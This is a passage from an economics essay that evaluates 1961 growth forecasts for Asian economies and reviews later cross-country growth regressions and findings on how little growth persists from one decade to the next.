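The absolute errors add up to 36.9 percentage points, an average of 3.1 points per economy. His projections averaged 1.7 per cent a year, and if he had projected that rate for every economy, the average error would have been 2.6 points. Judging each country's saving, administration and absorptive capacity made his forecasts less accurate on average.

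Part of his error was general pessimism, since the 12 economies averaged 4.1 per cent. But his judgements about individual countries were also poor. Raising all his projections by the same amount, so that their average is right, still leaves an average error of 2.3 points, compared with 2.1 points for a forecast of 4.1 per cent for every economy.

A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree. It is 1 if they match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The calculation takes the gap between each economy's two ranks, squares it and adds up the squares. India's gap of 11 places contributes 121, for instance, and the total is 450. For 12 economies the correlation is then

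1 − (6 × 450) ÷ (12 × 143) = −0.57

Shuffling the 12 names at random would give a result this low only about three times in a hundred. This shows that his ranking was no help in picking the fast growers, but it does not prove that his method was systematically backwards, because there are only 12 cases and neighbouring economies shared wars, markets and aid donors.

He was too optimistic about only three of the twelve economies: India, Pakistan and Burma. The other nine all grew faster than he thought they could even with as much capital as they could use. But on his own population figures, India, Pakistan and Burma had nearly three quarters of the people in the table, so the population-weighted average of his projections was 2.5 per cent a year, higher than the actual 1.9 per cent.

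The outcome figures also have flaws. South Korea's income per head jumps by 29 per cent between 1970 and 1971, and Ceylon's by 13 per cent between 1969 and 1970. Both jumps probably reflect a change in how statisticians compiled the series. Leaving out those two years lowers South Korea's growth to 6.4 per cent and Ceylon's to 2.5. The average error then falls to 2.9 points, but the error of the equal forecast also falls, to 2.4. The rank correlation becomes −0.64. The data set also covers Malaysia rather than the smaller Malaya of 1961.

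The best-known anecdote about these projections is that they had Ceylon richer than Taiwan and South Korea in 1976. By the same purchasing-power figures, Ceylon was already the poorest of the three in 1961, with 1,010 dollars per head against 1,124 in South Korea and 1,558 in Taiwan. The Philippines, at 1,511, was nearly level with Taiwan, although Rosenstein-Rodan's exchange rates had made it look more than 60 per cent richer. Some of the apparent reversal therefore came from errors in the countries' estimated starting incomes.

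Onishi's forecasts, which used each country's own record of turning investment into output, were more accurate. For the seven economies compared in the previous section, the midpoints of his ranges for total output growth from 1960 to 1970 have a rank correlation of 0.64 with actual growth. His average error was 1.9 points, against 2.1 if he had forecast his own average for every country. Growth fell within his range only in India and the Philippines, and exceeded it in the other five. He published in 1964, when several years of the decade had already passed. Still, he shows that someone using the methods and data of the period could do slightly better than guessing the same rate for every country.

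### Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan was already growing quickly. Its income per head had risen by 4.6 per cent a year from 1951 to 1961, so Rosenstein-Rodan's projection of 1.0 per cent implied that growth would nearly stop. He expected the population to grow by 2.8 per cent a year over the 15 years and the result was 2.4, but this accounts for less than half a point of the 6.5-point error. He had also seen an estimate that Taiwan was investing 21.1 per cent of its output, but he rejected it as too high and used 18.2.

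Much of the policy behind Taiwan's acceleration was also public by January 1961. Between 1958 and 1960 the government had replaced several exchange rates with a nearly uniform one, which made exporting more profitable, and had passed a law giving tax relief to investors. Nobody could have known how strongly firms would respond, but a forecaster could have known that growth was already fast and that the government was trying to raise it further.

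South Korea's elected government was less than a year old when Rosenstein-Rodan dated his paper. General Park Chung-hee seized power in May 1961, and his government launched the first five-year plan in 1962. Income per head did not rise that year. In 1964 the government cut the official value of the currency by about half, and it gave exporters cheap credit and tax exemptions. Growth then picked up, and in 1969 South Korea overtook the Philippines in income per head.

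South Korea's economic turnaround was still undecided in 1961 and would have been hard to recognise even two years later. At the end of 1962, a forecaster would have seen a military government with an ambitious plan that had not produced growth, and the same was true of many countries that stayed poor.

Economists disagree about why the policies worked. The usual explanation is that both governments made it profitable to sell abroad. Exporters had to match foreign competitors on price and quality, they could grow beyond a small home market, and they earned the dollars that paid for machinery. On this view, exports came first and investment followed.

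The economist Dani Rodrik disputed that order in *Getting Interventions Right* (1995). He argued that exporting did not become profitable enough during the 1960s to explain such a large boom, and that exports were at first too small a share of either economy to drive overall growth. If exports are 5 per cent of output and grow by 20 per cent in a year, for example, they add at most one percentage point to growth, and less if exporters import their materials.

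Rodrik thought that an investment boom came first. A new factory may be profitable only if its suppliers and customers invest too, so each firm waits for the others. The two governments got firms to invest through subsidies, direct pressure and state-owned companies that supplied what private investors needed. Investors then had to buy machines from abroad, and each country had to export to pay for them.

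His argument is strongest for the first few years. By the 1970s exports were a large part of both economies, and the investment probably could not have continued without the foreign currency they earned. The two accounts also overlap, because a devaluation helps exporters and a subsidised steel mill may too.

If export policy explains the boom, a forecaster in 1961 would have had to guess what a South Korean government that had not yet formed would do about the exchange rate. Rodrik's explanation relies on conditions the forecaster could have observed. He argued that government intervention succeeded because both countries started with a workforce that was well educated for the country's income level, and with income and wealth spread fairly equally. Land reform had broken up large holdings in both countries by the mid-1950s.

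These conditions would not have helped forecasters much, though. School enrolment in the Philippines was also high for its income, so only equality would have distinguished it from the other two, and few poor countries measured the distribution of income in 1960. Rodrik also saw the conditions as allowing good intervention to work, so they could not be used to predict whether a government would intervene well.

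### The Philippines

The Philippines grew faster than Rosenstein-Rodan projected until 1976, although it is the standard example of a country that forecasters favoured and that then did badly. Its growth also supported the World Bank's 1957 praise for many years, with income per head rising in every year but one from then until 1982.

Income per head then fell 19 per cent, from 2,412 dollars in 1982 to 1,964 in 1985, and in 2000 it was still slightly below its 1982 level, at 2,385 dollars. Hill and Jayasuriya (2020) note in *Some reflections on the state of development economics in Asia* that income per head only doubled in the half century after 1960, while it rose at least tenfold in some neighbouring countries.

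The weakness behind the crisis dated back to about 1950, when the government began rationing imports and foreign currency to protect local factories from foreign competition at home. Later it relied on high tariffs for the same purpose. The factories needed imported machines and materials but exported little, so the country had to pay for these imports by exporting crops, timber and minerals, or by borrowing.

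Ferdinand Marcos, president of the Philippines from 1965, borrowed heavily abroad in the 1970s. World interest rates then rose and the prices of the country's exports fell. After the murder of the opposition leader Benigno Aquino in August 1983, foreign banks stopped lending, and in October the government suspended debt repayments. Firms could not buy imported supplies, and total output fell by 7 per cent in both 1984 and 1985.

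A forecaster in 1961 could see that Philippine industry was protected but would not necessarily have thought this decisive. In the mid-1960s, when the Burmese economist Hla Myint divided Southeast Asia into outward-looking and inward-looking economies, he put the Philippines in the first group, with Malaysia and Thailand. Rosenstein-Rodan worried about the low saving rate, but he expected Filipinos to save more as their incomes grew, so that the foreign capital required would fall from 124 million dollars a year in the early 1960s to 19 million in the early 1970s. The opposite happened, and the borrowing that ruined the economy in the 1980s resulted from decisions made after 1961.

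### Ceylon

Ceylon, which became Sri Lanka in 1972, also did better than the projection, even when the suspicious jump in its figures is excluded. Rosenstein-Rodan had good reasons for a low projection. Investment and saving had fallen since the early 1950s, and he believed income per head had not risen for three years. He acknowledged that his figures might be too pessimistic.

His doubts look shrewd compared with the enthusiasm of others. Hill and Jayasuriya write that the departing British considered Ceylon a "model colony", with good schools, a largely local civil service and experience of elections, but they call its first quarter century of independence a disappointment. Governments tightened import controls until, by the early 1970s, little could enter without permission. They also took over bus companies and the port of Colombo in 1958, oil distribution in the early 1960s and the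 large tea and rubber estates in the 1970s.

In January 1961 a forecaster could therefore partly see where policy was heading, but not how far it would go. In 1977 a new government reversed much of that policy by freeing trade, and growth improved. Six years later civil war broke out between the government and Tamil separatists, and it lasted until 2009. The tension behind the war was already public in 1961. Parliament had made Sinhala the only official language in 1956, and anti-Tamil riots followed that year and in 1958. But a forecaster who noticed this could not have known that there would be a war, or that it would start 22 years later.

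Sri Lanka's income per head also kept growing during the war, rising by 3.3 per cent a year between 1983 and 2000. The country fell behind because South Korea and Taiwan grew about twice as fast for four decades. Its income per head more than tripled between 1961 and 2000, but fell from 90 per cent of South Korea's to 25 per cent. A forecaster could have predicted Sri Lanka's growth correctly and still have badly misjudged its position relative to the other two countries.

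### Burma and Indonesia

Burma's prospects looked reasonable in 1960. *The Burma Development Disaster in Comparative Historical Perspective* (Booth, 2003) puts growth in income per head at around 3 per cent a year from 1951 to 1960. But much of this growth was recovery from the Japanese invasion and the fighting of the Second World War, which had wrecked the economy, and income per head in 1960 was still below its 1938 level. Recovery growth usually slows once a country has repaired what it lost, so extending the 1950s rate was risky even without political upheaval.

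In March 1962 the army under General Ne Win overthrew Burma's elected government. The new regime nationalised foreign and Burmese businesses, starting with oil companies, and expelled many Indians, Chinese and Anglo-Burmans, who ran much of the country's commerce. It also banned new foreign investment in farming, mining and industry for export, and kept the currency so overvalued that growing rice for export was no longer worthwhile. The amount of rice available for export fell from about 2.8 million tons a year in the late 1930s to less than 0.5 million by the early 1970s.

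In a more careful account of the damage than the usual one, Booth argues that Burma's income per head mostly stagnated under Ne Win, with some improvement from 1976 to 1985, while exports collapsed. By her figures, income per head did not regain its 1938 level until 1976. This fits the slow but positive growth in the scoring table of 1.3 per cent a year, about half what Rosenstein-Rodan projected.

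There were signs before 1962 that Burma's army might take power. The country was fighting ethnic and communist rebels, and the armed forces received around 30 per cent of the budget for much of the 1950s. Ne Win had already run the country from 1958 to 1960, before handing power back after an election. A forecaster might therefore have given an army takeover a fair probability. Myint thought that policy had been hostile to foreign business and exporters even before the coup, though Booth considers this too harsh for the years up to 1962. It was still much harder to foresee that the army would close the economy, since South Korea's army did the opposite after taking power only ten months earlier.

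Indonesia is a clearer example. Booth notes that in the mid-1960s it resembled Burma, with large public deficits, rising inflation and an overvalued currency. Rosenstein-Rodan projected the lowest growth in the table for Indonesia, but at first it did even worse, as income per head fell from 1,066 dollars in 1961 to 930 in 1967. After a failed coup in 1965, General Suharto took power and appointed economists trained in the United States. They brought inflation down, unified the exchange rate and let in foreign investors. By 1976 income per head was 1,598 dollars. Forecasters could not have told from the economic data of 1961, or even of 1965, which of the two countries would change its policies.

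### Aid, war and other broken assumptions

The projections assumed enough foreign capital and no great upheavals. Neither assumption held, but the departures do not explain most of the errors.

Taiwan managed with less aid than he planned. He expected it still to need about 11 million dollars a year in the early 1970s, but the United States ended its regular economic aid in 1965. He assumed that private foreign investment in Burma would rise from 9 million dollars a year to 23 million, but Ne Win's government made that increase impossible.

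South Korea received money that nobody could have counted on in 1961. When it restored relations with Japan in 1965, Japan promised 300 million dollars in grants and 200 million in government loans over ten years, and South Korean firms and soldiers also earned dollars from the Vietnam War. The Japanese money came to 50 million dollars a year. Rosenstein-Rodan's own method, at three dollars of capital for each dollar of added output, roughly implies that this would raise yearly output by about 17 million dollars, or 0.7 per cent of the 1961 economy. The projection was too low by at least five percentage points a year, so the Japanese money explains only a small part of the error.

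India's shortfall is more understandable. Its projection depended on nearly 1,700 million dollars of foreign capital a year in the early 1960s, far more than any other country's. India fought China in 1962 and Pakistan in 1965, when the United States suspended new aid to both India and Pakistan, and the monsoon failed in 1965 and 1966. Total output grew by 3.3 per cent a year up to 1976 instead of the planned 5 per cent, and population grew by 2.2 per cent instead of 1.9. But on Onishi's figures, output had grown by only 3.6 per cent a year in the 1950s, so the target would have been hard to reach even in a peaceful decade. Growth in income per head did reach the projected rate later, at 3.4 per cent a year from 1980 to 2000.

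Pakistan's case is more extreme because the country split. The projection failed because of East Pakistan, which became Bangladesh after the war of 1971 and where income per head fell by 21 per cent between 1970 and 1973. West Pakistan, today's Pakistan, grew by 2.8 per cent a year from 1961 to 1976, slightly more than the 2.5 per cent projected for the whole country.

Shocks did not always do harm. According to Hill and Jayasuriya, the Vietnam War brought Thailand roads and American visitors without overwhelming it. Malaysia expelled Singapore in 1965, and Britain then prepared to withdraw military bases that accounted for about 5 per cent of Singapore's output. A forecaster who had foreseen both events in 1961 would probably have lowered the projection of 1.3 per cent growth a year, but Singapore grew by 7.1 per cent a year.

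### Income per head today

In 2025 South Korea and Taiwan each had an income per head of roughly 35,000 to 40,000 dollars at market exchange rates, while the Philippines and Sri Lanka had roughly 4,000 to 5,000. Adjusting for purchasing power would narrow the gap but not close it. In 1961 Rosenstein-Rodan, also using exchange rates, had ranked the Philippines and Ceylon (now Sri Lanka) above both Taiwan and South Korea in income per head.

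## The search for variables that predict growth

By the late 1980s economists had comparable income figures for about a hundred countries over 25 years, and could ask what the forecasters of 1960 should have looked at. They mainly used growth regressions, equations that relate a country's growth rate to features such as its schooling, investment and initial income. These equations typically account for about half of the differences in growth between countries. But they rely partly on information that nobody had in 1960, and economists still disagree about which variables belong in them.

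### Barro's equation

Barro (1991), in *Economic Growth in a Cross Section of Countries*, set the pattern for this work with data on 98 countries from 1960 to 1985. Poor countries had not generally been catching up. The correlation between income per head in 1960 and later growth was only 0.09. But among countries with similar schooling, the poorer ones had grown faster. To separate such influences, Barro put several variables into one equation:

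growth = constant + (coefficient × first variable) + (coefficient × second variable) + … + residual

The residual is the part of a country's growth that the equation leaves unexplained. A computer finds the coefficients that minimize the sum of the squared residuals across all the countries. Each coefficient measures how much growth differed, on average, between countries that were one unit apart on that variable and alike on the others.

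Easterly later re-estimated Barro's equation for 110 countries. His coefficients imply these differences between two countries that are otherwise alike:

| If one country has | its yearly growth per head differs by (points) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 dollars more income per head in 1960 | −0.55 |
| primary school enrolment 10 percentage points higher in 1960 | +0.27 |
| secondary school enrolment 10 percentage points higher in 1960 | +0.32 |
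| government consumption higher by 10 per cent of GDP | −0.69 |
| one more revolution or coup per decade | −0.25 |
| one more political assassination a year per million people | −0.35 |

The equation also has a constant of 2.3 points and subtracts a little for countries where investment goods are unusually cheap or expensive, which Barro took as a sign of distorted markets. A peaceful country might have an income of 1,000 dollars, with 90 per cent of children in primary school and 30 per cent in secondary school. If its government consumes 10 per cent of GDP and its investment prices are 0.2 away from the norm, its predicted growth is 2.3 − 0.55 + 2.43 + 0.96 − 0.69 − 0.13, or about 4.3 per cent a year.

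In this framework, schooling helps to explain East Asia's growth. South Korea's primary enrolment in 1960 was 94 per cent, compared with the 61 per cent Barro would have expected from its income. He estimated that high enrolment added 1.4 percentage points to South Korea's predicted growth and 1.2 points to Taiwan's. The predictions were still too low. South Korea grew by 6.0 per cent a year, compared with a prediction of 3.7 per cent, and Taiwan grew by 5.7 per cent, compared with 4.1 per cent. The prediction for Japan was almost exactly right. Countries in Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa grew about one percentage point a year more slowly than their other characteristics implied.

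A forecaster in 1960 could have looked up school enrolment, but enrolment was also high relative to income in the Philippines. The forecaster could not have known other variables in the equation, because Barro averaged government consumption over 1970 to 1985 and counted coups over the whole period. He acknowledged that slow growth may cause coups as well as result from them. If so, the coefficient on coups partly measures the effect of growth on politics.

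### Easterly's test of the four fast growers

Easterly asked how well the equation identified Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. He defined a miracle as growth in income per head of more than 5 per cent a year from 1960 to 1985, and calculated each country's chance of achieving one. Seven of the 110 countries achieved a miracle: these four, Japan, Malta and Gabon.

In his version of the equation, South Korea's residual was 2.9 points, which implies predicted growth of about 3.1 per cent. To pass 5 per cent, the country had to beat that prediction by at least 1.9 points. The standard error, which measures the typical size of a residual, was 1.4 points, so a country has roughly a 9 per cent chance of beating its prediction by 1.9 points or more.

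| Country | Chance of a miracle (%) | Grew by more than 5% a year? |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 60 | Yes |
| Singapore | 35 | Yes |
| Malta | 31 | Yes |
| Cyprus | 30 | No |
| Guyana | 24 | No |
| Hong Kong | 23 | Yes |
| Jamaica | 19 | No |
| Taiwan | 17 | Yes |
| Sri Lanka | 12 | No |
| Gabon | 12 | Yes |
| Uruguay | 9.0 | No |
| South Korea | 8.8 | Yes |

The equation gave 27 countries better odds than South Korea. They included Sri Lanka and three countries that Easterly counted as notable failures, Guyana, Jamaica and Uruguay.

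Still, the equation did much better than chance. Three of the seven countries with the best odds achieved miracles, while seven countries drawn at random would on average have included fewer than one. The odds for South Korea and the 27 countries ranked above it add up to between five and six miracles, and all seven miracles occurred in that group. Some of this success is automatic, because Easterly estimated the coefficients from the same growth rates. But the results suggest that the equation was better at estimating how many miracles there would be than at identifying which countries would achieve them.

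Easterly then tried an equation from *A Sensitivity Analysis of Cross-Country Growth Regressions* (Levine and Renelt, 1992) that adds investment and population growth. It reduced Singapore's residual to 1.7 points but left South Korea's at 3.2, and it ranked 16 countries, including Jamaica and Suriname, above Hong Kong. Taiwan was missing from the data. The investment figures were averages for 1960 to 1989, so a forecaster could not have had them. High investment may also be a result of fast growth, not only a cause.

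### Luck or a missing explanation

Many economists treated the large residuals of the four economies as a puzzle. Easterly thought they were mostly to be expected, because economists had chosen to study these countries for their fast growth. If growth were completely random, the four fastest growers would have the four largest residuals. If an equation has some predictive power, the fastest growers will tend to have both good characteristics and good luck, and the luck appears in the residual.

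The size of this effect depends on R-squared (R²), the share of the variation in growth that the equation accounts for. In a regression like this one, a country that grows one point faster than average has an expected residual of about 1 − R² points. Easterly's R² was 0.50, and South Korea grew about 3.8 points faster than the average country in Barro's data, so selection alone would give it an expected residual of about 1.9 points. About one point of its actual residual remains unexplained, less than the typical residual.

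T. N. Srinivasan pointed out in a published comment on Easterly's paper that a fast-growing country need not have a large residual. A good enough equation could explain its growth completely, as Barro's nearly did for Japan.

The other, Takatoshi Ito, objected more strongly. He thought large residuals showed that the equation's assumptions were wrong, and he called the luck theory an admission that the equation fitted badly. Ito suspected that growth does not follow a straight line. In the model he sketched, a country that saves little can settle at either a low or a high level of income. If its saving rate rises, or if political stability or better harvests push it hard enough, it leaves the low level and grows very fast until it approaches the high one. A regression that fits one line through countries at both levels and those moving up between them will leave the moving countries with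 large positive residuals.

The two theories differ about how long fast growth should last. Easterly expected the four economies to slow down in the 1990s, while Ito's model implies fast growth until a country has nearly caught up. The four decades of rapid growth in South Korea and Taiwan fit Ito's account better. But his theory would not have helped a forecaster much in 1960. It implies that some poor country might suddenly grow at 6 per cent a year after what Ito called a "fortuitous shock", but the forecaster would still have to guess where the shock would happen.

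Other explanations are too easy to find once the growth has happened. Easterly noted that any four countries have something in common, such as a Confucian work ethic or a high population density. Even "East Asia" seems to have become a standard category in development economics only after the region's growth had diverged from that of its neighbours.

### An index from the 1960s

In *Social Capability and Economic Growth* (1998), Temple and Johnson present the strongest evidence that forecasters could have done better. They used an index of social and economic development that the economists Irma Adelman and Cynthia Taft Morris published in 1967, based mostly on data from 1957 to 1962. Adelman and Morris therefore could not have shaped the index to fit the growth of the following decades.

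Adelman and Morris collected 41 indicators for 74 developing countries. Some came from published statistics, and others combined data with the judgement of about 30 country and regional experts. For the index, they used income per head and 22 social and political indicators, including literacy, the importance of the middle class and the role of the extended family.

Adelman and Morris combined these indicators using factor analysis. If literacy, newspaper reading and city living tend to be high in the same countries, they are taken as signs of a single underlying factor. The method estimates how closely each indicator follows that factor, then gives each country a score. Adelman and Morris left out two indicators, ethnic homogeneity and national integration, because including them produced rankings they considered wrong. The omission had little effect on the index, though it could have been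 a way to get the results they wanted. When Temple and Johnson put the two indicators back, the new index had a correlation of 0.98 with the original.

The index covers nine of the economies in Rosenstein-Rodan's projections:

| Economy | Adelman-Morris score | Rosenstein-Rodan's projected growth per head, 1961–76 (% a year) | Actual growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 1.05 | 1.0 | 7.5 |
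| South Korea | 0.85 | 1.4 | 7.8 |
| Philippines | 0.56 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Thailand | 0.50 | 1.2 | 4.4 |
| Sri Lanka | 0.35 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| Pakistan | −0.08 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| India | −0.28 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| Indonesia | −0.40 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Burma | −0.41 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

The scores have a rank correlation of 0.77 with actual growth, compared with −0.73 for Rosenstein-Rodan's projections for the same nine countries. Taiwan and South Korea had the highest scores among the Asian countries.

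The index predicted growth much less accurately outside Asia. Argentina had the highest score, at 1.91, and Venezuela and Jamaica also scored above Taiwan. Across the 60 countries in Temple and Johnson's regressions, the score alone accounts for only about 10 per cent of the variation in growth from 1960 to 1985.

It becomes much more useful in combination with initial income. Argentina was already fairly rich in 1960 and had less room to catch up, while Taiwan and South Korea were poor for their level of social development. Temple and Johnson estimated

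total growth over 25 years = 4.28 + 0.45 × score − 0.53 × log of 1960 income

where growth is the change in the logarithm of income per head. This equation has an R² of 0.36, compared with less than 0.01 for initial income alone. The typical error falls from 0.43 to 0.35, or from about 1.7 to 1.4 percentage points of growth a year. In terms of income after 25 years, a country that beats its prediction by a typical amount ends up 42 per cent richer than predicted, instead of 54 per cent.

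The equation also understates the differences in growth between countries. It predicts that South Korea would grow little more than one percentage point a year faster than the Philippines, with about 0.5 points coming from its higher score and about 0.6 from its lower starting income, based on purchasing-power figures for 1961. The actual gap between 1961 and 1976 was over five points a year, or about four without the suspicious jump in South Korea's income data.

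### Would the index have improved a forecast?

Temple and Johnson fitted their equation to the growth it was meant to predict. A forecaster in the early 1960s could have had most of the data behind the index, but not the coefficients 0.45 and −0.53, which were estimated from growth up to 1985. Most of the improvement depends on knowing that low initial income is an advantage for a given level of social development. A forecaster who agreed with Enke that low income was a handicap would have given initial income the wrong sign, even when using the same two variables.

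The choice of index also benefited from hindsight. Temple and Johnson chose it about 30 years after it was published, when economists knew which countries had grown. Researchers in the 1960s devised many other measures of development, and nobody had identified this one in advance as the best guide to growth. The fairest test would apply the index, with weights set beforehand, to countries or years that played no part in the choice.

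The index also distinguishes between regions better than between countries within them. Most of the lowest-scoring countries are in sub-Saharan Africa, where most countries grew slowly. When Temple and Johnson added separate terms for Africa, Latin America, East Asia and the industrial countries, the coefficient on the score fell from 0.45 to 0.23. When they also controlled for investment, schooling and population growth, it fell to 0.09 and was no longer statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced it.

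This weakens the claim that social development directly raises productivity. It matters less for the index's use in forecasting, because a forecaster in 1960 did not know which regions would do well and so could not have included those terms. An index that only ranked Africa low would have countered 1960s optimism about the continent. The high rank correlation for the nine Asian economies suggests that the index could do more, but nine neighbouring cases are weak evidence.

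Adelman and Morris graded each country's mass communications from its newspaper circulation and number of radios per head. This grade was a more robust predictor of growth than their full index. Together with initial income, it accounts for 28 per cent of the variation in growth, and it stayed significant with all the regional and investment controls. South Korea scored one and a half standard deviations above the Philippines, a much clearer gap than in schooling. Temple and Johnson suggest that newspapers and radios may reflect how far people trust one another and take part in civic life.

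They checked this result against 30 other variables, one at a time, and it usually held. It lost significance when they controlled for government budget balances, which they had for only 38 countries, and when they added some combinations of three variables. But they had singled out communications after comparing five social indicators, so the result may be partly luck. South Koreans' higher radio ownership also seems an unlikely reason for a lender in 1961 to have chosen their country over the Philippines.

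### Why the findings are fragile

Researchers have nearly as many candidate variables for explaining growth as there are countries to study. If someone tests 60 variables that have no connection with growth, about three will look significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Bruns and Ioannidis (2019) warn that when samples are too small to detect an effect reliably, researchers may keep trying different equations until one gives a significant result.

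Levine and Renelt tested how far published findings depended on such choices. They always included initial income, investment, secondary enrolment and population growth. They then added the variable they wanted to test, along with every possible combination of up to three others from a pool. For each regression they calculated a range of two standard errors on either side of the coefficient. They called the variable fragile if any of these ranges extended below zero and any extended above it. Almost every variable was fragile. The share of output that a country invested was one of the few with a robust link to growth, but a forecaster would have to predict investment too.

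In *I Just Ran Four Million Regressions* (1997), Sala-i-Martin objected that almost nothing could pass Levine and Renelt's test, because a single odd regression can fail a variable. He ran 30,856 regressions for each of 59 variables, using growth from 1960 to 1992, and only the Confucian share of the population passed. Since this share is zero for most countries outside East Asia, he noted that it does little more than identify the region's miracle economies. Initial income failed, although it was significant in all but 7 of its 32,509 regressions.

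Sala-i-Martin proposed looking at all the estimates for a variable instead of the two extremes, and giving more weight to regressions that fitted better. By this standard, 21 of the 59 variables had a reliable link to growth. They included the rule of law, investment in equipment and openness to trade.

That result is more encouraging for explaining growth than for forecasting it. At least seven of the 21 variables use data from after 1960, such as the number of years a country was open to trade between 1950 and 1990. Another eight describe religion or location. A forecaster in 1960 could have looked these up, but would not have known which religions or latitudes would go with fast growth.

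The results also depend on which countries are in the data. Sturm and de Haan (2005), in *Determinants of Long-term Growth*, used methods that limit the influence of unusual countries and found a different set of significant variables. South Korea and Taiwan are unusual, so a method that gives such countries less weight may work for the typical country but fail to predict the next case of exceptionally fast growth.

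Revisions to the income figures can matter just as much. Sala-i-Martin, Doppelhofer and Miller (2004), in *Determinants of Long-Term Growth*, averaged results over many regressions to estimate the probability that each of 67 variables belonged in the equation. Ciccone and Jarocinski (2009), in *Determinants of Economic Growth*, repeated the exercise with two successive editions of the Penn World Table, both covering growth from 1960 to 1996. Ten variables had a probability above 50 per cent in at least one edition, but only two of them did in both.

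The weighting is very sensitive to small changes in the data. With 88 countries, a regression's weight is proportional to its sum of squared residuals raised to the power of −44, so a data revision that lowers that sum by 1.5 per cent nearly doubles the weight (0.985 to the power of −44 is 1.94). When Ciccone and Jarocinski allowed only one variable at a time, the probability for years of openness fell from 84 per cent to 3 per cent between the two editions, while that for being in East Asia rose from 6 per cent to 97 per cent.

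Feldkircher and Zeugner (2011), in *Replicating The Impact of Data Revisions on the Robustness of Growth Determinants*, reply that much of the instability came from the particular set-up, and that results agree better when both editions of the Penn World Table cover the same countries. *Is Newer Better?* found that revisions to the table did more harm to research using annual data than to research on long periods. But *Growth regressions and data revisions in Penn World Tables* (2011) suggests that revisions can also undermine research using long-run averages.

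A forecaster may care less about this dispute than someone choosing policies. Openness and location in East Asia overlap in many countries, so equations that use either one could give similar predictions. But a government that wants faster growth needs to know whether openness itself raises growth, because openness is the only one of the two it can change.

### Convergence before and after 1990

The most dependable finding of this research seemed to be that the incomes of otherwise similar countries converge. Sala-i-Martin estimated that each year a country closed about 1.8 per cent of the remaining gap between its income and the level that its own schooling, policies and other characteristics would support. At that rate, the gap would halve in about 38 years. But a country whose characteristics supported only a low income could stay poor indefinitely, and many countries did stay poor.

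That pattern changed after the period Barro studied. In 2021 Dev Patel, Justin Sandefur and Arvind Subramanian reported that poor countries had on average been growing faster than rich ones since the mid-1990s, even without adjusting for other differences between countries. They were catching up slowly, mainly because of faster growth in developing countries. A forecaster who relied on the near-zero correlation in Barro's data would have missed this change.

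In the same year, Michael Kremer, Jack Willis and Yang You tested the early growth regressions on data from the decades since. The coefficients on investment, population growth and schooling had stayed fairly stable. Those on many other variables, including measures of policy and institutions, had moved much closer to zero. Poor countries had improved on many of these measures, but differences between countries were no longer associated with such large differences in growth. A forecast of growth after 1990 that used the older coefficients would have given these measures too much weight.

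## Why past growth says little about future growth

Easterly, Kremer and colleagues (1993) found in *Good Policy or Good Luck?* that most of the countries that grew fast in the 1960s did not keep growing fast in the 1970s and 1980s. This makes it risky to forecast growth by extending a trend. It also limits how much stable country features can explain. Most of the features in growth regressions, such as the quality of schools, change slowly, so if they set the pace of growth, the fast growers should have kept growing fast.

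### Growth from one decade to the next

The team calculated how fast output per worker grew in each country in the 1960s, the 1970s and 1980–88, then correlated the growth rates in each period with those in the next. This correlation, known as persistence, would be 1 if countries kept the same relative growth rates and 0 if growth in one period was unrelated to growth in the next. Persistence was between 0.1 and 0.3 for growth, but mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for country features such as schooling.

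When Easterly and colleagues compared growth in 1960–73 and 1974–88 across 115 countries, Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and Botswana did very well in both periods. Leaving out these five halved the already low correlation between growth in the two periods. The correlation was also low over longer periods, at only 0.12 between one 30-year period and the next for 23 countries with records going back towards 1870. Portugal's income per head, for example, shrank between 1900 and 1929 but grew faster than almost any other country's from 1960 to 1988.

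Bad data could also make growth look less persistent than it is. If statisticians overestimate output in 1970, growth looks too fast in the 1960s and too slow in the 1970s. The team tested for this by leaving a gap of a year or more between periods, so that no single error could affect both. Persistence stayed the same or fell.

Income levels are much more stable than growth rates. The correlation between countries' incomes per head in 1960 and in 1988 was 0.92, because differences in growth rarely last long enough to reorder countries. Rosenstein-Rodan predicted that the income ranking would barely change by 1976, which would have been a reasonable guess for most of the world.

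Two members of the team later repeated the exercise with data up to 2010 and as many as 142 countries. Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, reported these correlations for growth in income per head:

| Decades compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Adjacent decades | 0.24 to 0.36 |
| One decade in between | 0.08 to 0.28 |
| Two decades in between | −0.02 and 0.15 |

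### Export prices and other shocks

Easterly and colleagues looked for events that could push growth up in one decade and down in the next. The most important was a change in the terms of trade, the price of a country's exports relative to its imports. In the 1980s, a gain worth 1 per cent of GDP a year was associated with growth 0.85 percentage points faster.

That effect is surprisingly large. GDP at constant prices does not rise just because exports sell for more, and even if a country saved the entire gain and earned 20 per cent on it, growth would rise by only 0.2 points. The team suggested that growth rises further because workers and capital move into the booming export industry, or because a shortage of foreign currency had been holding the economy back, as the two-gap models of the 1960s assumed.

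War greatly slowed growth in a few countries. The estimates imply that civil war reduced Uganda's growth by 3 percentage points a year in the 1970s, while Israel's wars reduced its growth by only 0.2 points.

In the 1970s, policy variables such as school enrolment accounted for 26 per cent of the variation in growth that the other variables did not explain, and shocks for 14 per cent. In the 1980s, policy accounted for 10 per cent and shocks for 15 per cent. The part of growth that the team attributed to policies and other country features had a correlation of 0.63 between the two decades. The part due to shocks had a correlation of −0.08, so shocks did little to make growth persist from one decade to the next.

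Shocks can also make policy look worse than it is. Many growth regressions use the black market premium, the gap between the official and unofficial price of foreign currency, as a sign of bad policy. But the premium also rises when export prices fall or war breaks out. Once the team allowed for shocks, the estimated effect of the premium on growth in the 1980s fell by half.

### How much fixed traits can explain

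Suppose that a country's growth in any decade is the sum of three parts:

growth = world average + permanent country part + temporary part

The permanent part reflects everything about the country that stays the same, and the temporary part is a new, independent draw each decade. Call their variances across countries *P* and *T*. Two decades have only the permanent part in common, so the covariance between them is *P*. The variance of growth in each decade is *P* + *T*. Therefore

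persistence = *P* ÷ (*P* + *T*)

Persistence is thus the permanent share of the variation. If it is one third, *T* is twice *P*.

Averaging over several decades makes the temporary part smaller, because good and bad draws partly cancel. Over three decades its variance falls to *T*/3, so the permanent part accounts for

*P* ÷ (*P* + *T*/3) = 1 ÷ (1 + 2/3) = 0.6

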